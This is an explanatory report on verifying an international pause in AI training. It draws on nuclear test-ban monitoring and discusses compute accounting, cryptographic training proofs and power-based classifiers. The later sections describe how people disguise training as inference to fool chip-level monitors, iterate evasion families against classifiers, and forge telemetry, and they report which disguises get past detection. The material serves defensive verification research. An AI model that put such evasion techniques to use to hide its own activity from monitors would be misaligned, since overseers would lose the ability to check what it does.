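# Arms-control methods for verifying that AI training has stopped

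## What it takes to show that training has stopped

A pause in AI training is a commitment not to train AI models, or not to train them beyond a stated limit, for a period. Most proposals concern rival states, above all the United States and China. Each rival has a reason to cheat, because one that trains in secret while the others hold back comes out ahead. A pause therefore needs verification, in which one side (the verifier) checks whether the other (the inspected party) is keeping its word. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as a game between a leading and a following country. In that model, cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

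Arms-control experts have spent decades working out how to verify agreements on nuclear tests, warheads and chemical weapons. A pause in AI training is an awkward case of the same problem, because the verifier has to show that training did not happen.

### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights. It usually begins from random values and goes in steps. At each step the computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and adjusts all the weights slightly. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model on new data,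 also changes the weights and so counts as training. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, and does not change the weights.

Much of the difficulty arises because training and inference both run on AI chips, specialised processors (usually GPUs) that data centres hold by the thousand. A pause on training normally leaves inference legal, so the data centres keep running, and a verifier who finds one learns little about what it is being used for.

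Compute is the amount of calculation done, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring training through chips, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would need about 32 years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, while 10,000 chips working together with no loss of efficiency would need about 28 hours.

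What the verifier has to look for depends on what the pause forbids:

- **All training.** This is the simplest rule to write and the hardest to check, since fine-tuning a small model can take a few consumer graphics cards.
- **Training above a limit.** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. They put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models. A verifier of such a limit has to add up compute correctly, because a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit's remedy is to make every run start from random weights that a known generator produces from a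 short seed, so that the verifier can confirm the starting point.
- **Further training of one model.** Here other development may continue, and the verifier has to tell a new model from a copy of the frozen one that somebody has trained further.

Some proposals, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, restrict research into better algorithms as well as training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how compliance with such research restrictions could be checked.

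### Records of past training

Developers already save much of what a verifier might ask for. During a training run, they save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at a given step. Anyone with a checkpoint can compute its hash, a short string that is always the same for the same file. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Once a developer gives a verifier this hash, it cannot later pass off a different checkpoint as the original, and the hash does not reveal the weights.

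*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) builds a proof out of such records. The trainer keeps the starting weights, the order of the training data, and checkpoints along the way. The verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the results. A match is evidence that the trainer used the compute and did the steps correctly. Jia and colleagues intended the scheme for settling who owns a disputed model and for checking the work of hired machines. Later researchers found ways to forge these proofs with little compute, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recounts. Even a completely repaired scheme would not show that a pause is holding.

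Jia and colleagues were guarding against people who claim training they did not do, whereas someone who breaks a pause leaves out training they did. Suppose a developer trained models A and B and hands over a flawless transcript for A. The verifier could recompute every step of it, find no error, and still know nothing about B. A hash of a frozen checkpoint has the same limit. If the developer produces the file a year later and the hash matches, that file has not changed, but the developer may have spent the year training a copy, which would leave no mark on the original. Shavit, who wants companies to start publishing hashed transcripts now, concedes that this would not prove they had trained nothing else.

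Stronger cryptography does not show that training has stopped, because current systems only prove things about what the developer chose to commit. To commit a model or data is to fix it in advance, typically by handing over something like a hash. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts these systems by what they certify: that a committed model produced a given output, that each step of a training run used the committed data and weights, or that a run or its result has some particular property.

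Two systems from autumn 2026 illustrate this. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well one committed checkpoint performs on text that an auditor picks afterwards, without revealing the weights. It leaves the training process out of the proof because proving every step is impractical for large language models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to proving a negative. It records every update in a tamper-evident chain and rechecks a random 1% of them. It was tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and in the main multi-chip tests it lengthened each step by at most 19%. The method can certify that a given piece of data was *not* part of a run, but this covers only the data in question and a single declared run.

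*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that verifiers match every publicly available model to a verified training run. If all of them match, a significant unverified run becomes unlikely. This is decent evidence about companies that train models to sell them, but much weaker evidence about a state that breaks a pause, because that state has strong reason to keep its model secret.

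Shavit's own design can show that no undeclared training took place, because it ties the training records to hardware. Each chip saves a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the owner must produce a training transcript that accounts for every saved hash. An undeclared run would leave hashes that no transcript explains. The guarantee covers only monitored chips, so the verifier must know which chips exist and who has them. Shavit therefore adds a registry of chips that begins at the factories.

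### Checking everywhere it could have happened

Showing that something happened nowhere requires listing every place it could have happened and checking each one. Large training runs need a lot of compute, so for a pause the list is mainly of chips and the hours they ran. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method for this called compute accounting, in which a developer shows that none of its verified workloads contributed to a forbidden run and that together they add up to everything its data centres could have computed. In the version described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the remaining step is to argue that too few unverified chip-hours are left over for a violation.

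To rule out a forbidden training run, a verifier must account for almost all of a large cluster's computation. Ten thousand H100s at peak speed can do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, which is 26 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. If the verifier can explain 95% of that, the other 5% is still enough for a forbidden run. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, which helps the verifier by a factor of two or so. But a violator can save a checkpoint and resume the next month, so unexplained hours add up. Over a year, about 0.3% of the cluster's peak capacity would be enough.

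The declared hours also have to be accurate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who reports 80% inference and 20% training while using the whole facility for one large training run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turned this reasoning into a general scheme, starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. It has four checks:

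1. Declared work is what the inspected party says it is. If a data centre reports a month of inference, it was not training.
2. Declared work obeys the rules. An honest report can still describe a violation, such as a run that went over the limit.
3. Known data centres do nothing beyond the declared work.
4. There are no hidden data centres, and no scattered collections of chips big enough to serve as one.

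If all four hold, no violation can have taken place on the scale that Baker and colleagues consider, which is thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They expect smaller violations to be hard to distinguish from statistical noise. The scheme separates correctness from completeness. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Proofs of training help verify correctness. Completeness is the harder part to verify in a pause, and it is most of the problem under a ban on all training, because nobody will declare a forbidden run.

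A violator needs to get past only one of the checks and will pick the weakest. Suppose the verifier would catch a false report or a rule-breaking declared run 95% of the time, undeclared work in a known data centre 90% of the time, and a hidden data centre only 40% of the time. A sensible violator would build a hidden data centre, so the whole system would catch them about 40% of the time. Improving detection in known data centres from 90% to 99% wouldn't change that. Adding a second, independent method that also had a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre would raise the total to 64%.

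Baker and colleagues add two qualifications. The weakest check may cover a route to violation too expensive to be worth taking. A violator might also split the work between unexplained hours in known data centres and a small hidden one, so that neither part is large enough to count as a violation. They suggest setting the threshold for each check below the overall threshold, for instance at half.

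### What the absence of an alarm is worth

Suppose the checks have run and found nothing. How confident should the verifier be? Three numbers matter. Let p be the prior, the probability that the verifier gave to a violation before checking; d the detection probability, the chance that a real violation raises an alarm; and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that permitted activity raises one. By Bayes' theorem the probability of a violation, given no alarm, is

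p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Radar engineers use the same terms for a target that does not appear, as in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019).

If p = 20% and f = 1%, then out of 1,000 cases, 200 are violations and 800 are innocent, and 792 of the innocent cases raise no alarm. If d = 90%, 20 of the violations also raise no alarm, so violations make up 20 of the 812 cases without an alarm, or about 2.5%. If d = 40%, as with the hidden data centre above, 120 violations raise no alarm, and the share is 120 out of 912, or about 13%. A clean result from the weaker system therefore lowers the probability of a violation only from 20% to about 13%.

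The false-alarm rate hardly affects the chance that there is a violation when no alarm goes off. At f = 10%, that chance is 2.7% instead of 2.5%. The rate matters much more when an alarm does go off. With d = 90%, an alarm means a violation 96% of the time if f is 1%, but only 69% of the time if f is 10%. Follow-up checks are the usual way to deal with false alarms. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), on finding nuclear warheads in orbit, assumes no false alarms, on the grounds that a second inspection would rule them out.

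The prior, p, is the weakest part of the calculation because no instrument measures it. It comes from intelligence, past conduct and guesses about motive. If p is 50% instead of 20%, a clean result at d = 90% leaves about a 9% chance of a violation. The prior may also depend on the verification itself. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) divides possible treaty partners into those who will violate regardless, those who will comply regardless, and those whom the risk of detection deters. If the last group is large, a high d lowers p before any inspection takes place.

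Repetition helps, but less than the formula suggests. A second clean round at d = 40% would reduce the 13% to about 8% if the rounds were independent. Often they are not, because a method that missed a hidden data centre in May will probably miss it in June for the same reason. Either way, the figure never reaches zero. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that "We will not prove the negative," and considers how much doubt to accept a political judgment.

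Better methods raise d, and arms control has had longer than any other field to develop them. Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties for AI would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has handled before. Four arms-control methods are relevant to a pause. Remote monitoring detects an activity's signature, the physical effect that reveals it, as seismometers do with underground nuclear tests. Declared inventories commit a state to a baseline that inspectors can compare with what they find. Secrecy-preserving measurements let an inspector confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. Challenge inspections let one party demand to inspect a suspect site at short notice, under managed-access rules that let the host shield anything irrelevant to compliance.

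## How nuclear test bans are monitored from a distance

A nuclear explosion releases so much energy so quickly that it disturbs the ground, sea or air far beyond the borders of the country that sets it off. Outsiders can therefore look for tests without entering anyone's territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans nuclear explosions of any size, depends on this remote detection. The treaty is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already runs the treaty's sensor network, the International Monitoring System.

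### What the stations pick up

When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. By February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) had certified 307 of these 337 facilities as meeting its technical standards. It certified another, in Antarctica, in October, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026).

*The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the National Research Council of the US National Academies, explains that which stations matter depends on where a test takes place. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out underground tests after failing to agree on the number of inspections. Every known test since 1980 has taken place underground, so most of the monitoring is done by the 170 seismic stations,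 which measure ground movements. Fifty send data continuously, and the CTBTO draws on the other 120 once those fifty have detected something.

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover the oceans because sound travels very far in water. Some use underwater microphones, and others use seismometers on land that register the sound when it strikes the shore. A repair in 2026 gave the network full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026). Sixty infrasound stations detect the sound waves, too low for people to hear, that explosions in the atmosphere produce.

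All these instruments measure energy, and a large enough chemical explosion would produce much the same readings as a nuclear one. The 80 radionuclide stations help distinguish the two by sampling the air for radioactive particles, and the plan is for 40 of them to measure radioactive xenon as well. Splitting atoms creates these substances, and chemical explosives do not. Xenon is especially useful after an underground test. The rock traps most particles, but xenon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep up through cracks and drift away on the wind. The relevant forms decay within days or weeks, so finding them means that atoms split recently. Reactors and medical isotope factories also release some xenon, and analysts have to rule those out by comparing the proportions of different forms and tracing the wind backwards. If the proportions fit an explosion and the wind leads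 back to the site of a suspicious tremor, the evidence of a nuclear test is close to conclusive. Finding no xenon is much weaker evidence that there was no test, because a tester may manage to keep the gas underground.

### Locating an event and identifying it

A good seismic station records tens or even hundreds of signals a day. The first step is to identify which signals at different stations came from the same event. Software then estimates the event's latitude, longitude, depth and starting time, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the estimate until the calculated times match the actual ones as closely as possible. The resulting location has an area of uncertainty, usually an ellipse, because waves travel at different speeds through different rock and nobody knows the Earth's structure exactly. The National Research Council found that analysts could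 locate even small events to within 1,000 square kilometres in well-studied regions. An event that is definitely more than 10 kilometres down is unlikely to be an explosion, because that is deeper than a tester could readily place a device.

Many of the main stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. The order in which a wave reaches the sensors shows the direction it came from. Combining their recordings also cancels some of the background noise. In theory, 16 sensors can detect a signal four times weaker than one sensor can, but the gain is smaller in practice (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*).

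Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes by how they move the rock. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides and mainly produces P-waves, which move the ground back and forth along the direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong waves along the Earth's surface and strong S-waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists therefore compare the body-wave magnitude, m_b, measured from P-waves that pass through the Earth's interior, with the surface-wave magnitude, M_s, measured from the waves along the surface. If a shallow earthquake and an explosion have the same m_b, the earthquake has the larger M_s.

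This comparison works well for large events recorded thousands of kilometres away. For small ones, the surface waves disappear into the background noise. Analysts then use the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at high frequencies, recorded at stations within about 1,600 kilometres. A high ratio suggests an explosion. The National Research Council reports that this method has identified explosions as small as a few tonnes. It needs nearby stations and knowledge of the rock between them and the event. Rock in some regions weakens S-waves much more than P-waves, which can make an earthquake look more like an explosion.

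The CTBTO supplies data and some technical screening, and the treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Many states also have their own sensors. The American ones, which include satellites that look for flashes and radiation, are better overall than the international network, but they are largely secret, so American diplomats can't easily use the results to convince others. Every member state can get and keep a copy of the international data, which the stations authenticate to guard against tampering.

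### How small a test could go unnoticed

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, the energy it released, from its magnitude. For Lop Nur, China's test site, the formula in the National Research Council's report is

m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT). A one-kiloton test there has a magnitude of 4.45. In Nevada, where the rock carries P-waves less well, the first number is 4.05. The difference matters a good deal. The Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan followed the same formula as Lop Nur, so an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton Soviet test would have put it at about 510 kilotons. Below magnitude 4, the council replaces 0.75 with 1, which gives a larger and more cautious estimate.

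The CTBTO says its network can currently identify events consistent with a nuclear test if the yield is about 500 tonnes or more. Its designers aimed for one kiloton. The council's 2012 figures for detection are lower: about 200 tonnes for global monitoring, about 20 tonnes where there are stations within 1,600 kilometres, and about 5 tonnes if a state allowed sensors at its test site. These figures are for explosions that nobody tries to hide, and the 20-tonne figure applies to countries that the United States watches closely. Detecting and locating an event also does not establish what it was.

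Monitors who try to detect smaller nuclear tests also pick up more earthquakes. About 21 seismic events a day worldwide exceed magnitude 4, and the number grows tenfold each time the threshold drops by one unit of magnitude. At small yields, a tenfold drop in yield lowers the magnitude by about one, so halving the yield that monitors want to detect roughly doubles the number of events they have to sort through. Mines add to the total, since they use several million tonnes of chemical explosives a year.

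In 2002 an earlier National Academies committee found only two plausible ways for a state to hide a test. It could muffle the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling, or it could test in a mining area, where large chemical explosions are common. The committee thought both were hard to do successfully and likely enough to be caught, except at very low yields. If a state did not try to hide a test, the committee expected the finished network to detect and identify it anywhere at yields of at least one kiloton. It put the detectable yield underground at 10 to 100 tonnes, but warned that proving an explosion of less than a few kilotons was nuclear might take an on-site inspection.

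Small tests could therefore go undetected, and the Academies also considered what a cheater would gain from them. Liang (2026) summarises their 2012 findings in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help improve some designs and check compact ones. States with long testing experience are the most likely to get away with such tests, but they already have reliable weapons thousands of times more powerful. New strategic weapons would require larger tests, which the monitors would probably detect. The Academies concluded that the secret tests experienced states could carry out would add little to the threat those states already pose.

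This argument is weaker for China than for Russia or the United States. Rombach (2026) points out in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* that China had carried out only 45 tests by 1996, against 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States, and with poorer instruments. Rombach thinks China could use small tests to check its computer simulations and develop weapons of less than a kiloton for use in a regional war. In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), Julien de Troullioud de Lanversin, a nuclear engineer in Hong Kong, says that China needs testing "much more than the U.S. does."

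### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to conceal its testing and was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. The United States had reported concerns about activity at Lop Nur since 2019, but according to Liang, this was the first time it had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty.

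Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded the same day. He said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this (quoted in Rodgers and Bermudez, *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement in rejecting the charge (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). China called the accusation "outright lies" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests (AFP, *China rejects US claims of secret nuclear tests*, 2026). President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again.

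On 17 February the United States gave details. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT, and that it was almost certainly a single explosion. Floyd then said in a second statement that the CTBTO had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and "with this data alone" it was not possible to say with confidence what had caused them.

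Floyd's two statements are compatible, but the first was easy to misread, because most people would take "no event consistent with a nuclear test" as evidence that there was no test of any size. It would be good evidence against a test of 500 tonnes, but it is almost worthless as evidence against a much smaller or well-muffled one, because the network would probably have reported the same thing either way. Suppose the network had a 5% chance of flagging such a test and a 1% chance of a false alarm. By Bayes' theorem, somebody who thought beforehand that a test was 20% likely should still think it about 19% likely after hearing that the network had found nothing.

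NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found that the signal had strong P-waves compared with its S-waves, which fits an explosion. It added that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when the data come mainly from one station, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the US claim. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science, thought that a few tonnes of chemical explosives could have caused the shaking, and that nothing published so far showed that it was an explosion, was nuclear, or came from the test site.

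The size of the event doesn't show what caused it either. For the magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, the council's two versions of the formula give a yield of about 5 or 20 tonnes. The US State Department estimates 10 tonnes, according to Rombach. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that it might be tens of tonnes, but that a muffled explosion could have been hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton. So the same small signal could have come from an earthquake, a legal experiment with ordinary explosives, or a serious weapons test. Even if it was a nuclear test, it could have been meant to make sure that China's weapons won't go off by accident, which Michigan Public (2026) describes as the benign explanation.

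Rombach sees the 12-second gap as a clue, because an explosion can hollow out or weaken the rock, and the cavity may then collapse and cause a second tremor. On this reading, the signal fits neither a natural earthquake nor a normal mining blast. Neither NORSAR nor the CTBTO goes that far, and Science notes that pairs of ordinary earthquakes can look the same. The CTBTO's published locations for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. If they were accurate, the second event could not be the collapse of a cavity left by the first. But NORSAR warned that the signal could not be located precisely, so the distance may just be measurement error.

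Kitov searched for events that the standard analysis had missed by comparing the network's recordings with those of earlier events from the same area. The method can find signals about ten times weaker than the standard analysis can. For 21 to 23 June 2020, it produced 30 candidate events in the region around Lop Nur, where the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin lists one. Most happened at times of day that suggest mining and other industrial work. No analyst has reviewed the candidates, and Kitov doesn't identify any of them as the alleged test. The result mainly shows how many events of this size have causes other than nuclear testing.

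Other kinds of evidence have not helped so far. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 2020 and from 25 June, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change, but the site is large and an underground test may leave no visible trace. The United States has not said whether its aircraft collected radioactive gas, which would be far stronger evidence than the seismic signal. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was any intelligence beyond the public seismic data. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, argues that recordings from China's own dense network of seismometers could resolve the question, but outsiders have little access to them. The treaty would allow on-site inspections, but only once it is in force.

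No other government had confirmed the accusation by 17 February, when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reviewed the case. In August, Rombach still considered the evidence inconclusive, but serious enough that Germany should reckon with a possible violation. In September, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of muffled tests, according to Singh's *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

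Below the threshold, then, each side could keep its original view despite the network's data. An explosion-like signal from one distant station should make everyone think a test somewhat more likely, but not by enough to settle a strong disagreement. The treaty makes this problem worse because it bans explosions of any size, while the network can identify only those above about 500 tonnes. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest, as a fallback if the United States insists on testing, that the nuclear powers could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, and monitor them openly. The legal limit would then be close to what the sensors can check, but some tests that are now forbidden would be allowed.

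### When remote monitoring works

The network has a good record of detecting tests of a kiloton or more, partly because its instruments are sensitive. It detected and located North Korea's announced tests of 2006 and 2009 without difficulty.

Nuclear tests are much easier to detect from a distance because the tester cannot avoid releasing energy. A state that wants to know whether its one-kiloton device works has to set off an explosion that releases about 4 × 10¹² joules almost instantly. Muffling the explosion weakens the seismic waves but requires a lot of construction, and because the result is uncertain, the state still risks being caught.

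Few permitted activities look like a large nuclear test. About 13 earthquakes a day worldwide exceed the magnitude of a 500-tonne test at Lop Nur, but earthquakes move the rock differently from explosions. Single chemical explosions of that size are rare. Smaller tests are harder to identify because there are around 370 events a day at magnitude 2.75, the signals are weaker, and many of the events are mining blasts. Radioactive gas can still distinguish nuclear from chemical explosions at that level, if any escapes.

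The tester also has little control over the sensors. Seismic waves hardly weaken between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source, so stations abroad can monitor for large tests even in a country the size of China. Monitoring for small tests requires nearby stations, and the suspected state often controls the closest ones. In 2020 the best public recording came from Kazakhstan, while China withheld most of its own data.

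A detection threshold is good enough only if violations below it would gain the violator little. The National Academies could accept that some small tests would go undetected because they did not expect those tests to change the military balance. If a 300-tonne test gives China a weapon it could not otherwise have trusted, the same network with its 500-tonne threshold protects China's rivals much less.

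## The physical traces of AI training

A large training run can release as much energy as a small nuclear test, but over weeks. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 1.1 and 2.2 trillionths of a joule per 16-bit operation on Nvidia's A100 chip. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, uses about as much energy as an explosion of 260 to 520 tonnes of TNT. Spread over 30 days, this averages less than one megawatt, and the heat leaves the building in warm air or water.

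Other countries are unlikely to notice training on a small number of chips. Data centres with tens of thousands of chips are much easier to spot. Satellites can show that they exist and often that they are running, but a verifier needs a sensor on site to find out whether they are training models.

### What satellites can show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group tracks data centres with satellite images, building permits and company statements. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can estimate roughly how much power the chips can draw from the number and size of the fans. Epoch AI expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure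 about 80% of the time. For one Google building in Omaha, its estimate from seven cooling towers almost exactly matched the capacity stated in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Analysts can then estimate computing capacity from power, using what is known about which chips the owner has bought. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of about 199,000 H100 chips. It lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as speculative. So outsiders can estimate the capacity of a known data centre fairly well without being sure who uses it, and with even less certainty about what it is used for. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90%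 confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Satellite images are best at tracking construction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had been offered permits for 15. Both cases show that outsiders can catch false or incomplete statements about a site. But once a data centre is running, its exterior hardly changes, and ordinary images show little more than the cars in the car park.

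Thermal images can also show whether the building is giving off heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre in use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks is probably enough to show useful detail. Thermal images would be good evidence if a pause required data centres to shut down completely, but if the pause allowed inference, the buildings would stay warm anyway.

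Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres draw a high, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges also draw a high, steady load. They also find that satellite images become unreliable for identifying data centres below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because smaller data centres can use the same cooling equipment as hotels and supermarkets. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger verification methods.

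### Why training has a rhythm

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of examples through the model. They then run a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation. In a large run, many chips share the work, so they have to exchange and combine their results before updating the weights.

Chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they communicate. Based on published measurements, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a typical training step takes about a second, that chips calculate for 55% to 80% of that time, and that their power draw falls by about 30% while they communicate. The weight update also leaves a trace because it mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, which takes less power than the forward and backward passes.

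Inference uses only forward passes, without the backward passes and weight updates of training. A server that answers many users at once also keeps adding and removing requests, so its power draw should not settle into a regular pattern.

The rhythm is clearer in large runs because each step has to wait for the slowest chip, so all the chips speed up and slow down together. With 10,000 chips in step, the swing in power is 10,000 times as large as for one chip. Fluctuations that are independent from chip to chip partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, or about 100 times for 10,000 chips. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of only about 0.4% of its power draw. In large data centres, the swings are big enough that data-centre and grid operators treat them as an engineering problem.

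### Sensors on single chips

The most detailed recordings so far come from a probe next to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings at ten million samples per second. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 510 were of training and 170 of inference, using 17 open models, and the other 250 were of other states, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. They trained a classifier to sort the recordings into these three groups.

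The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, which suggests that a much cheaper sensor would be enough.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. To imitate a verifier facing a new disguise, they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four. The hardest disguise to detect hides small weight updates among a lot of inference. The classifier caught fewer of those recordings, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 88% for its detection rate. Its measurements were averaged over the whole five seconds of each recording, so an update that took up only about 1%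 of that time barely affected them.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during a weight update. This raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The result is promising because training a model requires updating its weights. But they wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, so the 98% is little evidence of how well the rule would detect a future disguise designed to evade it too. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings held back from its calibration.

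The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% for the models whose slowdown Gargiulo and Kulp report. A violator could still accept that, at least for a small run. The study's main limits are that it used a single chip and recorded inference only while the models processed prompts. Generating an answer, which takes up much of a chatbot's time, works differently and has a different power pattern.

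Putting a probe on every chip would require a lot of equipment. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and did nearly as well on types of chip absent from its training data.

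Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which an evader invented new ways to disguise training and a monitor retrained its classifier on them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. The classifier usually caught more than 90% of examples from a family left out of its training. In the hardest case, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it caught only 43%. After training on examples of that disguise, it caught all of them. It caught at least 99.6% of disguises that spread training over several chips, probably because the chips still had to exchange data. But these tests involved at most eight chips, and a large training run uses thousands.

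An operator who controls the chips can also forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them before they reach the verifier. Kimpson and colleagues say such protections don't exist yet. An external probe avoids this problem because the operator can't change what it records without changing the work the chip does.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute stretches in which no training took place. There are 2,880 half-minutes in a day, so a chip that only did permitted work would raise nearly 90 false alarms a day. A verifier therefore has to combine many readings before accusing anyone, which works well if the errors are random but much less well if the classifier always mistakes one kind of permitted work for training.

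### One meter for a whole data centre

In their study of data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues try to avoid putting sensors on individual chips. The verifier would instead put a single meter on the data centre's power supply and look for the once-a-second rhythm. A fairly ordinary meter would do, as long as it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

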